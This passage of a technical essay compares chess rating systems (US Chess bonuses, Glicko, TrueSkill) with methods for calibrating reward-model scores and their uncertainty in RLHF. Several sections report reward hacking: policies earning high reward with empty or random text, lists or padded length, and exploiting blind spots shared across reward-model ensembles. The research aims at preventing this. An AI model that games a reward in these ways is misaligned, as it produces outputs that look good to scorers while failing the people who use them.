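US Chess then repeats the calculation using the opponents' new ratings, which reduces the points people lose when an underrated junior beats them. The first pass raised this player's rating to about 1774, so an opponent who lost to her now has an expected score of 0.40 instead of 0.50. If his K-factor is also 32, he loses 12.7 points instead of 16.

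Some bonuses go to players who were merely lucky. If the true strength of the player in the example is 1700 and no games are drawn, she will score at least 4 out of 5 in about 19% of such events. She will earn an average of 5.8 bonus points per event without improving. A player rated above 2355 with 50 earlier games has a K-factor of 14.5. Against equally strong opponents, he gets a bonus only for a perfect score, and his bonuses average 0.4 points per event. Most bonus points therefore go to weaker players and newcomers.

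### Steering by the bonus threshold

The committee monitors players aged 35 to 45 who have established ratings (more than 25 games) and have been active in the current year and at least the three before it. It compares their average rating with the average for late 1997 and adjusts B accordingly.

| In force from | B | What the committee had found about the group |
|---|---|---|
| before 2008 | 10 | – |
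| June 2008 | 6 | average down by about 11 points |
| August 2012 | 8 | about 23 points below the 1997 level, but rising |
| March 2014 | 10 | at the 1997 level, with inflation expected |
| June 2015 | 12 | clearly above the 1997 level |
| June 2017 | 14 | still rising |
| February 2023 | 12 | down by about 20 points in a year |
| January 2025 | 10 | well below the 1997 level |

Before the first change, US Chess recalculated a year of ratings with lower thresholds. The group's average came out about 5 points higher with B at 8, and another 4 points higher with B at 6. The average rose more after the actual cut. In 2009 US Chess reported that it had risen by 10 points in the first year, which left it about 60 points below the target. According to US Chess, it then rose by about 20 points in 2009, 3 in 2010 and 16 in 2011, although B stayed at 6.

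A delay may explain part of the difference. A bonus first raises the rating of the player who earns it, and her opponents' ratings rise only later, when they win some of those points from her. A one-year simulation misses much of this later rise. In 2010, when the group was still 40 points below the target, US Chess noted that some committee members feared the delayed gains would push ratings above it.

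The group's average can also move because its members change. The group covers eleven birth years, and every year one birth year enters and another leaves. If the players who enter are rated 110 points lower than those who leave, the average falls by about 10 points even if ratings haven't drifted.

B sets the rate at which points enter the pool, so the value that keeps ratings level depends on how fast other causes add or remove points. In May 2013 US Chess increased K-factors, particularly for players between 1800 and 2200. In 2014 it reported that ratings were on target but that the committee had raised B to 10 because simulations predicted inflation. The increase was too small, and a year later US Chess described ratings as "uncomfortably higher" than in 1997. The committee then raised B again.

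With the bonus threshold B at 14, US Chess found in 2018 that the increases had largely levelled off. After the pandemic, the same threshold was too high. US Chess suggested in 2023 that juniors had kept improving during two years with few tournaments and then taken points from adults. The committee voted six to one to lower B. US Chess's *Ratings Bonus Threshold Changing* (2023) explains that the change also applied to online ratings because all the federation's rating systems use the same B. A correction for tournament players therefore also adds points to online blitz ratings, whether or not those have deflated.

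US Chess ratings fell slightly further in 2024, and the committee lowered B again in 2025. In 2026 Glickman reported that ratings had rebounded modestly but were still below their late-1997 level. The committee left B at 10 because the latest cut was so recent.

### Is the monitored group stable?

On his web page *US Chess Ratings*, Glickman calls players aged 35 to 45 an "arguably stable" group. It excludes improving juniors and most players whose strength has declined with age. But the stable age range that Sonas found among FIDE players ends at 38, so some of the American players may already be declining. The target is still valid because it compares them with players who were the same age in 1997.

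A more serious difficulty is that the two groups are different people, since everybody in the 1997 group is now over 60. If active 40-year-olds today play better than those of 1997 did, perhaps because they have trained with computers, bringing their average rating back to the old level deflates ratings in the skill sense. An analysis of moves from both periods could show whether today's players are better.

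Floors also distort the average. An established player's floor is the highest multiple of 100 at least 200 points below his peak, and these floors start at 1200. A player who peaked at 1941 cannot fall below 1700, however badly he plays. *US Chess Ratings Workshop* (Glickman, 2024) proposes counting the established ratings that end in 00. Without floors, about 1% would, so any excess indicates how many players a floor is holding up. In 2026 Glickman still found clusters of players at such ratings. The group's average therefore probably understates how far its ratings would have fallen without floors.

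### What extra points cannot repair

A bonus can only add points, so when ratings were too high in 2015, the most the committee could do with B was raise it and wait for improving juniors to bring them down.

Adjusting the average also leaves the spread uncorrected. If the lower half of a list is 50 points too low and the upper half 50 points too high, the average is still right. In 2008 the group's average had dropped by 11 points, but its lower-rated members had lost nearly 50. In 2019, with the average stable, US Chess noted that the group's ratings were spreading out, especially at the extremes. In 2026 Glickman reported that the spread might be widening again. Lowering B gives more points to weaker players than to masters, so it may reduce the spread a little, but the committee chooses B to correct the average. FIDE's compression in 2024 corrected the spread directly.

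Converting ratings from an outside scale can mislead a federation. In 2013 US Chess fitted the formula 180 + 0.94 × FIDE rating for adults rated up to 2000. To keep using it after FIDE's reform, the committee had to remove FIDE's bonus from each rating first, which gives the corrected formula of 2024. The faulty version that Glickman presented at the workshop, 932 + 0.564 × FIDE rating, results from applying the bonus a second time instead of removing it.

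### Setting the zero of a reward model

A developer can shift all of a reward model's scores immediately, whereas points added to a rating pool take time to spread among the players. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training with reward models, OpenAI subtracted a constant from the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero. It did the same for InstructGPT, using example answers written by contractors. A positive score then means, roughly, that an output is better than the average human one.

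Subtracting a single constant from every reward score cannot correct differences between prompts. If human answers to legal questions average −1 and human recipes average +1, with equal numbers of each, the overall average is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting a constant also doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels out.

Some developers fix the unit as well. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a policy that soon learned to earn high rewards with empty lines and random characters. The researchers then rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. Training became more stable, but learning was slow. They attribute the slow learning to PPO's cautious updates, though the rescaling may have contributed to both effects. If the original standard deviation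 was 5, dividing by it has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty five times as large. Rescaling does not make random characters score lower than a proper summary.

A running average moves with the scores it summarizes, so subtracting it does not anchor a scale as subtracting a fixed reference would. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an image-generation method that tracks the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards for each prompt and uses them to normalize rewards. If the policy's average reward on a prompt rises from 1 to 3, an image with a reward of 3 gets a high normalized score early in training and a score near zero later. This helps the optimizer compare images, but it removes the policy's progress from the normalized scores.

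### Centering each pair

Developers can also fix the constant for each prompt while fitting the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

η × ( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )²

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and η a small positive number. Scores of 6 and 4 have a sum of 10 and incur a penalty of 100η. Scores of 1 and −1 predict the same verdict and incur none. The paper used this to put several reward models on a common level before combining their scores. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that scores mathematical solutions, so the method is still current.

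Under this penalty, zero is the midpoint between the scores of the two answers a judge compared. Both answers may be excellent on an easy prompt and poor on a hard one. The midpoint also moves when a developer collects comparisons from a better policy. Reward models fitted to the same pairs can share a zero, but models from successive rounds of training generally will not.

The penalty also compresses the scale when answers appear in several pairs. Suppose the correct scores for three answers are 2, 0 and −2, and judges compare the first with the second and the second with the third. The scores in these pairs sum to 2 and −2, so the penalty pulls the outer scores inward even though the three scores average zero. A small η keeps this effect small.

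Human ratings provide an outside measure of the level of reward scores. In OpenAI's summarization project, labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, using written guidance that defined 4 as acceptable but open to significant improvement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove that fitting a reward model to ratings determines the constant added to all the scores for a prompt, which fitting it to comparisons does not. If people's ratings of the answers to a prompt average 3 and the model's scores average 5, the average squared error includes (5 − 3)² = 4, however well the model reproduces the differences between answers. Training reduces this error by lowering the scores for that prompt. The scale can still drift if the raters' standards change.

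### Subtracting a reference answer

Instead of changing the reward model, a developer can compare each new answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Subtracting the reference answer's score removes the prompt's constant. This alone changes nothing for GRPO, where the constant cancels anyway. It matters when the developer then puts the difference through the logistic function σ, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes:

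reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the new answer y to the reference y_ref. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and grows fastest when the two answers have equal scores. The method averages the reward over several reference answers to make training more stable, since with only one reference, an error in its score would affect every reward for that prompt.

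The upper limit reduces the benefit of exploiting an error. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 units above the reference, and another scores 12 above it because of a fault that the reward model overrates. The bounded rewards are 0.88 and almost 1, so the faulty answer still ranks first. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the faulty answer over the honest one by about 3, compared with the KL penalty's reference policy. With the raw scores, it would multiply them by e^100.

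The reference score has to be subtracted before the logistic function is applied. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that logistic outputs of Bradley-Terry reward models often lie close to 0 or 1. For example, the function turns scores of 6 and 8 into 0.998 and 0.9997, which are nearly equal. Subtracting a reference score of 7 first gives 0.27 and 0.73.

This may explain the training problems reported in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025). The researchers first used raw scores as rewards for answers about satellite and aerial images. Training was very unstable, and the scores outweighed a second, rule-based reward. Logistic and similar functions brought the scores into a known range but made learning too slow. The researchers finally used a reward based on reference answers, even though this limited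 training to questions that had them.

### Counting wins against anchors

A judge that compares two answers directly doesn't need scores. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason about two answers and name the better one. For each prompt, a fixed reference policy wrote eight anchor answers, and a new answer earned 0.1 for every anchor it beat. They compared this reward with others, including one that counted an answer's wins against the other seven in its group. The table gives results for policies that reasoned before answering, with 8-billion-parameter judges and reward models. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 results are win rates against GPT-4's answers, and WildBench results are scores out of 100.

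| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Judge's probability of preferring the answer to one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

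Most of the improvement seems to come from counting wins, since scoring an answer by its wins against its own group worked nearly as well as scoring it by its wins against anchors. Anchors gave the better result in 16 of 20 comparisons across two judge sizes, two kinds of policy and five benchmarks, but the margin exceeded two points only once. The comparisons share judges and policies, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments.

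Anchors did not save work in this setup, although Wang and colleagues present them as the more efficient method. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair within the group takes 28. Using eight anchors takes fewer judgments only when a group has more than 17 answers. Adding anchors brought diminishing gains, and with 256 anchors performance stopped improving or fell slightly, perhaps because many were nearly the same.

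Wang and colleagues argue for anchors from a fixed policy because anchors written by the current policy would improve during training, so an unchanged answer would beat fewer of them and receive a lower reward. For GRPO, this argument is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes any fall common to all its answers. But a developer still needs fixed anchors to plot the reward over time.

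### When the policy outgrows its anchors

Fixed anchors work poorly when the policy beats all of them. The table below shows two answers that are always two units apart, so judges should prefer the better one 88% of the time. Each answer is compared with eight equally good anchors and earns 0.1 per win.

| Lead of the worse answer over the anchors | Its chance of beating an anchor | The better answer's chance | Difference in expected reward | Standard deviation of the worse answer's reward |
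|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.3% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The difference in reward between the answers falls from about three times the reward's random variation in the first row to about a fifth of it in the last row. The better answer is still better by the same amount, but the anchors no longer show this.

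Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. If eight answers all lead the anchors by five units, they win every comparison in about 65% of groups. The rewards in those groups are equal, so they provide no training signal. In most of the other groups, one answer loses a single comparison by chance. It gets a reward of 0.7 and the others get 0.8. After the division, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others has 0.38, so training strongly discourages an answer that was no worse than the rest.

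The policies trained by Wang and colleagues were probably far from this point. Their win rate on AlpacaEval2 rose from 27.4% to 39.4%, a gain of about half a unit on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the anchors came from the starting policy, the trained policy would beat them only about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so a late decline would not show in their results. A policy could reach the lower rows of the table through longer training or by finding answers that the judge overrates.

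A reference answer used with the logistic function has the same limitation, since leads of 5 and 7 units give nearly equal rewards of 0.993 and 0.999. The developer has to replace the old anchors with better ones, which lowers the rewards. An answer that led the old anchors by three units earned 0.76 on average, but it earns 0.40 against new anchors of its own quality. To continue a chart across the change, the developer needs judgments that compare the old anchors with the new ones.

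### Zero, unit and plain errors

One anchor fixes the zero of a scale, and a second can fix its unit. Suppose people prefer a good anchor answer to a mediocre one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.0 in log-odds. A new reward model scores them 4.4 and 1.4, a gap of 3.0. Subtracting 1.4 from the new scores and multiplying by ⅔ restores the old unit, so another answer's score of 5.9 becomes 3.0. Estimating the gap between the anchors requires many human verdicts, because with 100 of them the standard error is still about 0.3. Developers can pool pairs from many prompts to estimate the unit more precisely, provided the new model stretches the scale by the same factor everywhere.

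No correction of this kind can fix a wrong ranking. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) shows a reward model that scored an empty summary above a real one. The model also gave empty summaries of two different posts scores of 6.66 and 3.14, but that difference might be harmless, since each post is a separate prompt with its own constant. Anchors drawn from ordinary summaries would not have revealed the misranking, because none of them is empty.

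### Rescoring a fixed set of judged answers

A developer can combine these ideas in a standing test. The developer collects answers to a few hundred prompts from people, the initial policy and a recent checkpoint, and adds known failures such as empty or repetitive texts. Several people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and rate each answer on a scale with a written description of each level. The developer keeps the set out of training and scores it with every new reward model.

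The average score of the unchanged answers shows how far the zero has moved. The verdicts show whether the unit is still right. A one-unit lead should give a win rate of 73%, and 400 comparisons at that lead are enough to distinguish this from 65%. The share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly tests the ranking, and the developer should calculate it separately for each source of answers. With 400 pairs from each source, a drop from 75% on old answers to 65% on recent ones is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Such a drop would mean that the reward model has not kept up with changes in the policy, even if its scores for the old answers have not changed.

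Answers should not be chosen for the anchor set because an earlier reward model scored them highly. US Chess made a related mistake when it converted ratings for the World Youth Chess Championship. The American participants had qualified through very high American ratings, so their FIDE ratings were lower than the usual conversion formula predicted, and its committee had to fit a separate formula for them. Answers chosen for their high scores are likewise overrated on average. A new reward model with different errors would score them lower, and the developer might mistake this for deflation.

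Unlike the players US Chess monitors, these answers do not change over time. The developer can ask people to judge some of the old pairs again, and if the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the judges' standards have changed. The set still needs new answers from each recent checkpoint, because the policy keeps moving away from the old ones. Keeping most of the earlier answers each time keeps scores comparable between rounds. If 400 answers remain and their score changes have a standard deviation of one unit, the average change has a standard error of only 0.05 units.

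## Tracking the uncertainty of a score

A fixed set of judged answers can be used to measure a reward model's average accuracy, but not to identify which scores in the current training batch are reliable. Elo ratings have the same limitation. Someone who plays every weekend and someone who last played ten years ago can both be rated 1700, with no indication that the second rating is less certain. Glickman devised the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to record this difference in certainty. It stores a rating deviation (RD), the standard error of the rating, alongside each rating. A player with a rating of 1700 and an RD of 50 has a true strength between about 1600 and 1800, with 95% confidence.

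### The rating deviation

An RD grows while a player is idle. After t rating periods without a game it becomes

√(RD² + c²t), but never more than 350

where 350 is the RD of an unrated player and c sets how fast old results lose their value. Suppose an organiser thinks that an active player's RD of 50 should return to 350 after 100 idle periods. Then 50² + 100c² = 350², so c² is 1,200 and c is about 34.6. The RD rises to 61 after one idle period, 120 after ten and 250 after fifty.

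Games bring it down again. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, a description of a later version, restates the formulas. Each opponent's result gets a weight

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD_opp²/π²)

where RD_opp is the opponent's deviation and q = ln 10/400 converts Elo points into Bradley-Terry units. The weight is 0.99 for an opponent with an RD of 50 and 0.67 for one with an RD of 350. Glicko also multiplies the rating difference by g before computing the expected score E. A player with a 200-point lead should therefore score 76% against the well-known opponent but only 68% against the unknown one, who may be much stronger than the list suggests. The new deviation RD′ and rating r′ follow from

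1/RD′² = 1/RD² + q² Σ g² E(1 − E)

r′ = r + q RD′² Σ g (S − E)

with one term in each sum for every game. The product E(1 − E) measures how much a game can reveal. It is 0.25 for an even game and 0.01 when one side is a 99% favourite.

*Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post by a developer of the chess site Lichess, quotes an example that Glickman uses to explain the system. A player returning after many years beats one who plays every weekend, and both are rated 1700. Under the Elo formula that US Chess used, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. If the returning player has an RD of 350 and the regular has an RD of 50, Glicko gives the winner 175 points and takes 4.8 from the loser. The winner's RD drops from 350 to 248, and the loser's hardly changes. An underrated newcomer therefore takes far fewer points from established players than under Elo's rule. Bringing an RD of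 350 down to 50 takes about 49 even games, and with c at 34.6 a player needs about 16 games per period to keep it there.

The invented tournament in *Glicko-Boost* shows the same effect on losers. Two players, rated 2265 and 2255, each score half a point from six games. The player with an RD of 70 loses 54 rating points, while the player with an RD of 200 loses 173.

### Erratic players, returning players and cautious rankings

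In the original system, every player's RD grows at the same rate, c. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, gave each player a separate rate, called volatility, which rises when results don't fit the rating. A run of surprising wins may mean that a player has suddenly improved, so the system increases the player's RD, and the rating can then change more. Glicko-2 calculates in the same unit as a reward score. The usual starting volatility of 0.06 in that unit adds uncertainty of about 10 Elo points per period.

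US Chess does not store RDs, but its K-factor formula uses a player's number of earlier games for a similar purpose. That number doesn't shrink when the player stops competing. In 2026 Glickman reported that the ratings committee was considering reducing the effective game count of players who return after a long break. For a player rated 1700 who enters a five-game event, lowering the count from 20 to 5 would raise the K-factor from 32 to 80. The committee had a tentative proposal but had not settled on a method.

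Some systems also use uncertainty to decide what to publish. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for the video game Halo, ranks players by a cautious score, the estimated mean minus three deviations. A newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33, so the cautious score is 0. If strength is normally distributed around the mean, the chance that a player's strength is below the cautious score is about 1 in 700. Lichess leaves players with a high RD off its leaderboards. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* explains that this removes "peaksitters", who stop playing after a lucky streak to protect a high rating.

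A cautious score can drift upward even when a player's estimated strength stays the same. If a TrueSkill player's mean stays at 25 while the deviation falls to 1, the cautious score climbs from 0 to 22. A rise on a chart of cautious scores may therefore reflect better play, a more certain estimate, or both.

### What plays the part of idle time

A saved answer does not change with time as a chess player does, so a frozen reward model's score for it stays just as reliable. Time alone is therefore the wrong counterpart to a chess player's absence. Training instead changes the distance between the answers the policy writes and the answers in the comparison data.

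A Bayesian last layer makes this precise. The method treats the reward model as a fixed network that turns an answer into a list of features z, followed by a last layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Instead of a single best set of weights, it estimates a normal distribution of plausible ones. The deviation of a score is then

√( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

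where d is the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison, p is the predicted chance that the first one wins, I is the identity matrix, and λ expresses how strongly the method favours small weights before it sees any data. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information, just as each game adds E(1 − E) in Glicko. The fall of uncertainty after games therefore carries over almost unchanged.

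The uncertainty of a reward score grows with the answer's distance from the training comparisons, rather than with time as a player's rating uncertainty does. Suppose answers have two features, the amount of detail and the use of lists. In 400 evenly matched comparisons, the answers differ by one unit in detail, but in only four of them do they also differ by one unit in lists, in directions that cancel out. With λ at 1, the entries of H are 101 for detail and 2 for lists. The score of an answer with one unit of detail and no lists then has a deviation of 0.10. With no detail, one unit of lists gives a deviation of 0.71, and five units give 3.5, or about 610 Elo points. If training pushes the policy towards lists, the scores become less certain even though the reward model hasn't changed.

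*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds such a layer to a finished reward model without retraining it. The layer has only about 512 parameters, so the calculation takes little compute. But the method depends on the features being right. If the network represents an invented citation with the same features as a real one, the deviation is small for both.

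Other methods measure an answer's distance from familiar ones without using the verdicts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares an answer's features with those of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, and penalises the distance, scaled by how much each feature normally varies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the output of a frozen one on familiar answers. The predictions tend to be worse on unfamiliar answers, and the size of the error becomes a penalty when choosing the best of several answers. Both methods penalise an excellent new kind of answer as readily as a faulty one, because they measure only how unusual an answer is.

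### Two kinds of spread

Many developers estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or training data. The standard deviation of their scores for one answer serves as its RD. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model can add a different constant to its scores, which can distort this estimate. If three models score two answers 2 and 1, 5 and 4, and −1 and −2, the gap is 1 in all three, but the scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 3. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore recommends the penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. Developers can also measure the standard deviation of the difference between two answers' scores, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

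A reward model can also report a distribution directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one answer beats another is the total probability of all pairs of ratings in which the first answer's rating is higher. With 32 billion parameters, the model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that it ranks answers accurately, but the benchmarks do not test whether it is more likely to be wrong when its distribution is wide.

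An RD measures missing information, which more games would supply, but a wide distribution may instead reflect disagreement among judges. If half the judges rate a blunt answer 2 and the other half rate it 8, an accurate model should predict both ratings, no matter how many judgments it has learned from. A developer who penalizes all spread will train the policy to avoid answers on which people disagree.

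*RewardUQ* tested four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty due to missing information: two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a public benchmark. They counted a prediction as confident if the score ranges for the two answers did not overlap, and scored a method higher for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the training sets. The starting network mattered more than the method. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not train any policies, so the results cover ordinary answers, not answers an optimiser has selected for high scores.

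### Why an uncertain score deserves a discount

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example in which one answer scores slightly higher than another, but its score is much less certain. The paper calls the lower-scoring answer the more reasonable choice.

Uncertain high scores should be discounted because of selection. A high score with a large possible error is more likely to be high because of the error. If two scores were both right on average, the higher one would still be the better choice for a developer who cares only about average quality, even if it were less certain. Suppose quality varies with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer scores 3.1 with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and another scores 3.0 with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. By the rule that Gao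 and colleagues proved for normal errors, the expected qualities are 1.55 and 2.97.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the direction of the adjustment depends on the question one asks. They replace the single score by a distribution p of possible rewards. One derivation treats the reward as unknown and averages over p in a way that favours answers with a chance of being excellent, so uncertainty raises the score. The other imagines an opponent who may replace p with a worse distribution, but who has to pay β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the opponent can reach is

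−β ln( average of e^(−r/β) )

where the average is over p. This value is never above the mean reward. Hahami and colleagues recommend it against overoptimization, where the concern is that the policy will find the reward model's errors.

### From the mean to the worst case

Three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores approximate this formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared them in training. The table shows their results for an ordinary answer and for one with a fault that only one member of the ensemble detects.

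| | Ordinary answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from five reward models | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −2.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lowest score | 1.8 | −2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The mean still prefers the faulty answer, while the other two rules reject it.

When β is very large, the imagined opponent can change almost nothing and Hahami and colleagues' formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The approximation can fail badly for other distributions. Take ten reward models, of which eight give an answer 3 and two give it −1, so that the mean is 2.2:

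| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

At a β of 0.1, the approximation is far below anything that any of the ten models reported.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If refitting the ensemble doubles all scores, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the same coefficient makes the penalty twice as large relative to the reward. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead, as TrueSkill does, avoids this because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

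### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and optimised answers against the combined scores.

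When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented overoptimization with both kinds of labels, but using the mean did not prevent it with noisy labels.

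The decline in quality was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only delayed it. Adding a small penalty, with β at 0.01, stopped it without reducing quality. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, and this stronger penalty limited the policy's improvement. Uncertainty and the KL penalty therefore seem to restrain the policy in partly different ways. The KL penalty discourages every departure from the initial policy, while an ensemble more strongly discourages departures that its members score differently.

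An ensemble can run on little extra compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single network that had three output layers, and the two reached similar gold scores. However, the three outputs share all their features, so they can disagree in fewer ways.

*Helping or Herding?*, by researchers at Google, reached a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues did in the same year. The researchers pretrained five language models from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two with different pretraining each ranked the same 16 answers, their top answers differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of the models, most of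 all when the KL penalty was weak.

An ensemble needs this divergence to detect errors, and diverse pretraining provided more of it. On the summarization task with the largest reward models, a larger evaluation model preferred the best-of-n answers to those of the starting policy in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any cautious rule, and taking the lowest score worked worse. Hahami and colleagues suggest that taking the lowest score discards too much when an ensemble is small or its members are alike.

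### When all the members are wrong together

The same experiments produced faults that no ensemble caught. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training, around 50% of answers did when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. The members all gave these answers high scores, so the spread of their scores gave no warning.

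*Helping or Herding?* attributes this to how ensembles behave far from their data. Near the boundary between good and bad answers, small differences in training make the members score answers differently. Far from the data, they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction. An RD does not have this weakness in the same form, because it grows while a player is inactive, whatever their past results, whereas an ensemble's deviation grows only if its members diverge.

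The different designs explain some of the contrast with Coste and colleagues' results. Randomly reversed labels favour no particular kind of answer, so much of the resulting error differs between ensemble members, and averaging their scores reduces it. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the members learn from the data or from their pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* used human verdicts and looked for specific faults in the answers, while a gold score could miss faults that the ensemble also misses.

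Glicko also has a protection that uncertainty estimates for reward models lack. A large RD makes the next result count for more, so an uncertain rating corrects itself quickly once the player competes. The returning player, for example, gained 175 points from one win. With a reward model, a new answer usually gets no verdict that could correct its score. Marking the score as uncertain makes training more careful but does not make the score more accurate.

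Recent methods therefore change how much training relies on an uncertain score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adjusts the weight of each answer's advantage according to how uncertain its score is, much as Glicko gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. It measures uncertainty by conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a held-out sample to set the width of a range. The usual guarantee for such ranges assumes that new answers resemble the sample, and training undermines that assumption. The method gave more useful uncertainty estimates than the alternatives on three sets of preference data, but it has not yet been tested broadly in reinforcement learning.

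*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines whether an error could reverse the sign of an advantage, which would make the optimiser encourage an answer it should discourage. With a Bayesian last layer, the probability of a reversal is Φ(−|A|/s), where A is the advantage, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An answer 0.5 above its group's mean has a 2% chance of a wrong sign if s is 0.25, and a 31% chance if s is 1. The paper's own method uses a related worst-case rule, based on how far the last layer's weights would have to move to change the sign.

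### Farming the uncertainty

Competitors can exploit a measure of uncertainty just as they exploit ratings. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, describe this in Glicko-2 and in the system of TopCoder, a site for programming contests. Both make larger rating changes for players with erratic results. Players can alternate between very strong and deliberately weak performances until their measured volatility is high, then play honestly, and the larger gains more than make up for the earlier losses.

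EbTech, one of the two authors, posted a simulation based on the real contest results of a leading programmer known as tourist. Under TopCoder's formula, he would have been rated 3284 if he had played honestly. In the manipulated version, he played normally for 45 rounds, came last on purpose in the next 45 whenever his rating was above 2975, and then played normally for 15 more. He finished at 3807. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) reports that players of the mobile game Pokémon Go used a similar trick against a ranking based on a version of Glicko-2.

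Ebtekar and Liu's own system, Elo-MMR, removes the incentive. Its uncertainty about a player's rating depends on how many contests the player has entered and when, but not on the results. They prove that, with everything else fixed, a better placing in any past contest can never lower a player's current rating.

A policy in training can't exactly copy this trick, which requires accepting losses now for larger gains later, because an ordinary update only makes currently high-scoring answers more probable. But a policy can still exploit the uncertainty term. Some methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertain answers, and a policy can get that bonus with text on which the reward models merely disagree. A penalty for uncertainty instead favors answers that all the reward models overrate by the same amount.

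Small ensembles make such answers easier to find because they measure variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimate as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. If the five scores for each answer vary independently with a true variance of 1, about 9% of answers will have a measured variance below 0.25, and a group of 16 has a 78% chance of containing at least one. Choosing the answer with the best penalised score favours answers whose variance is underestimated by chance, just as choosing the player with the highest rating favours lucky players.

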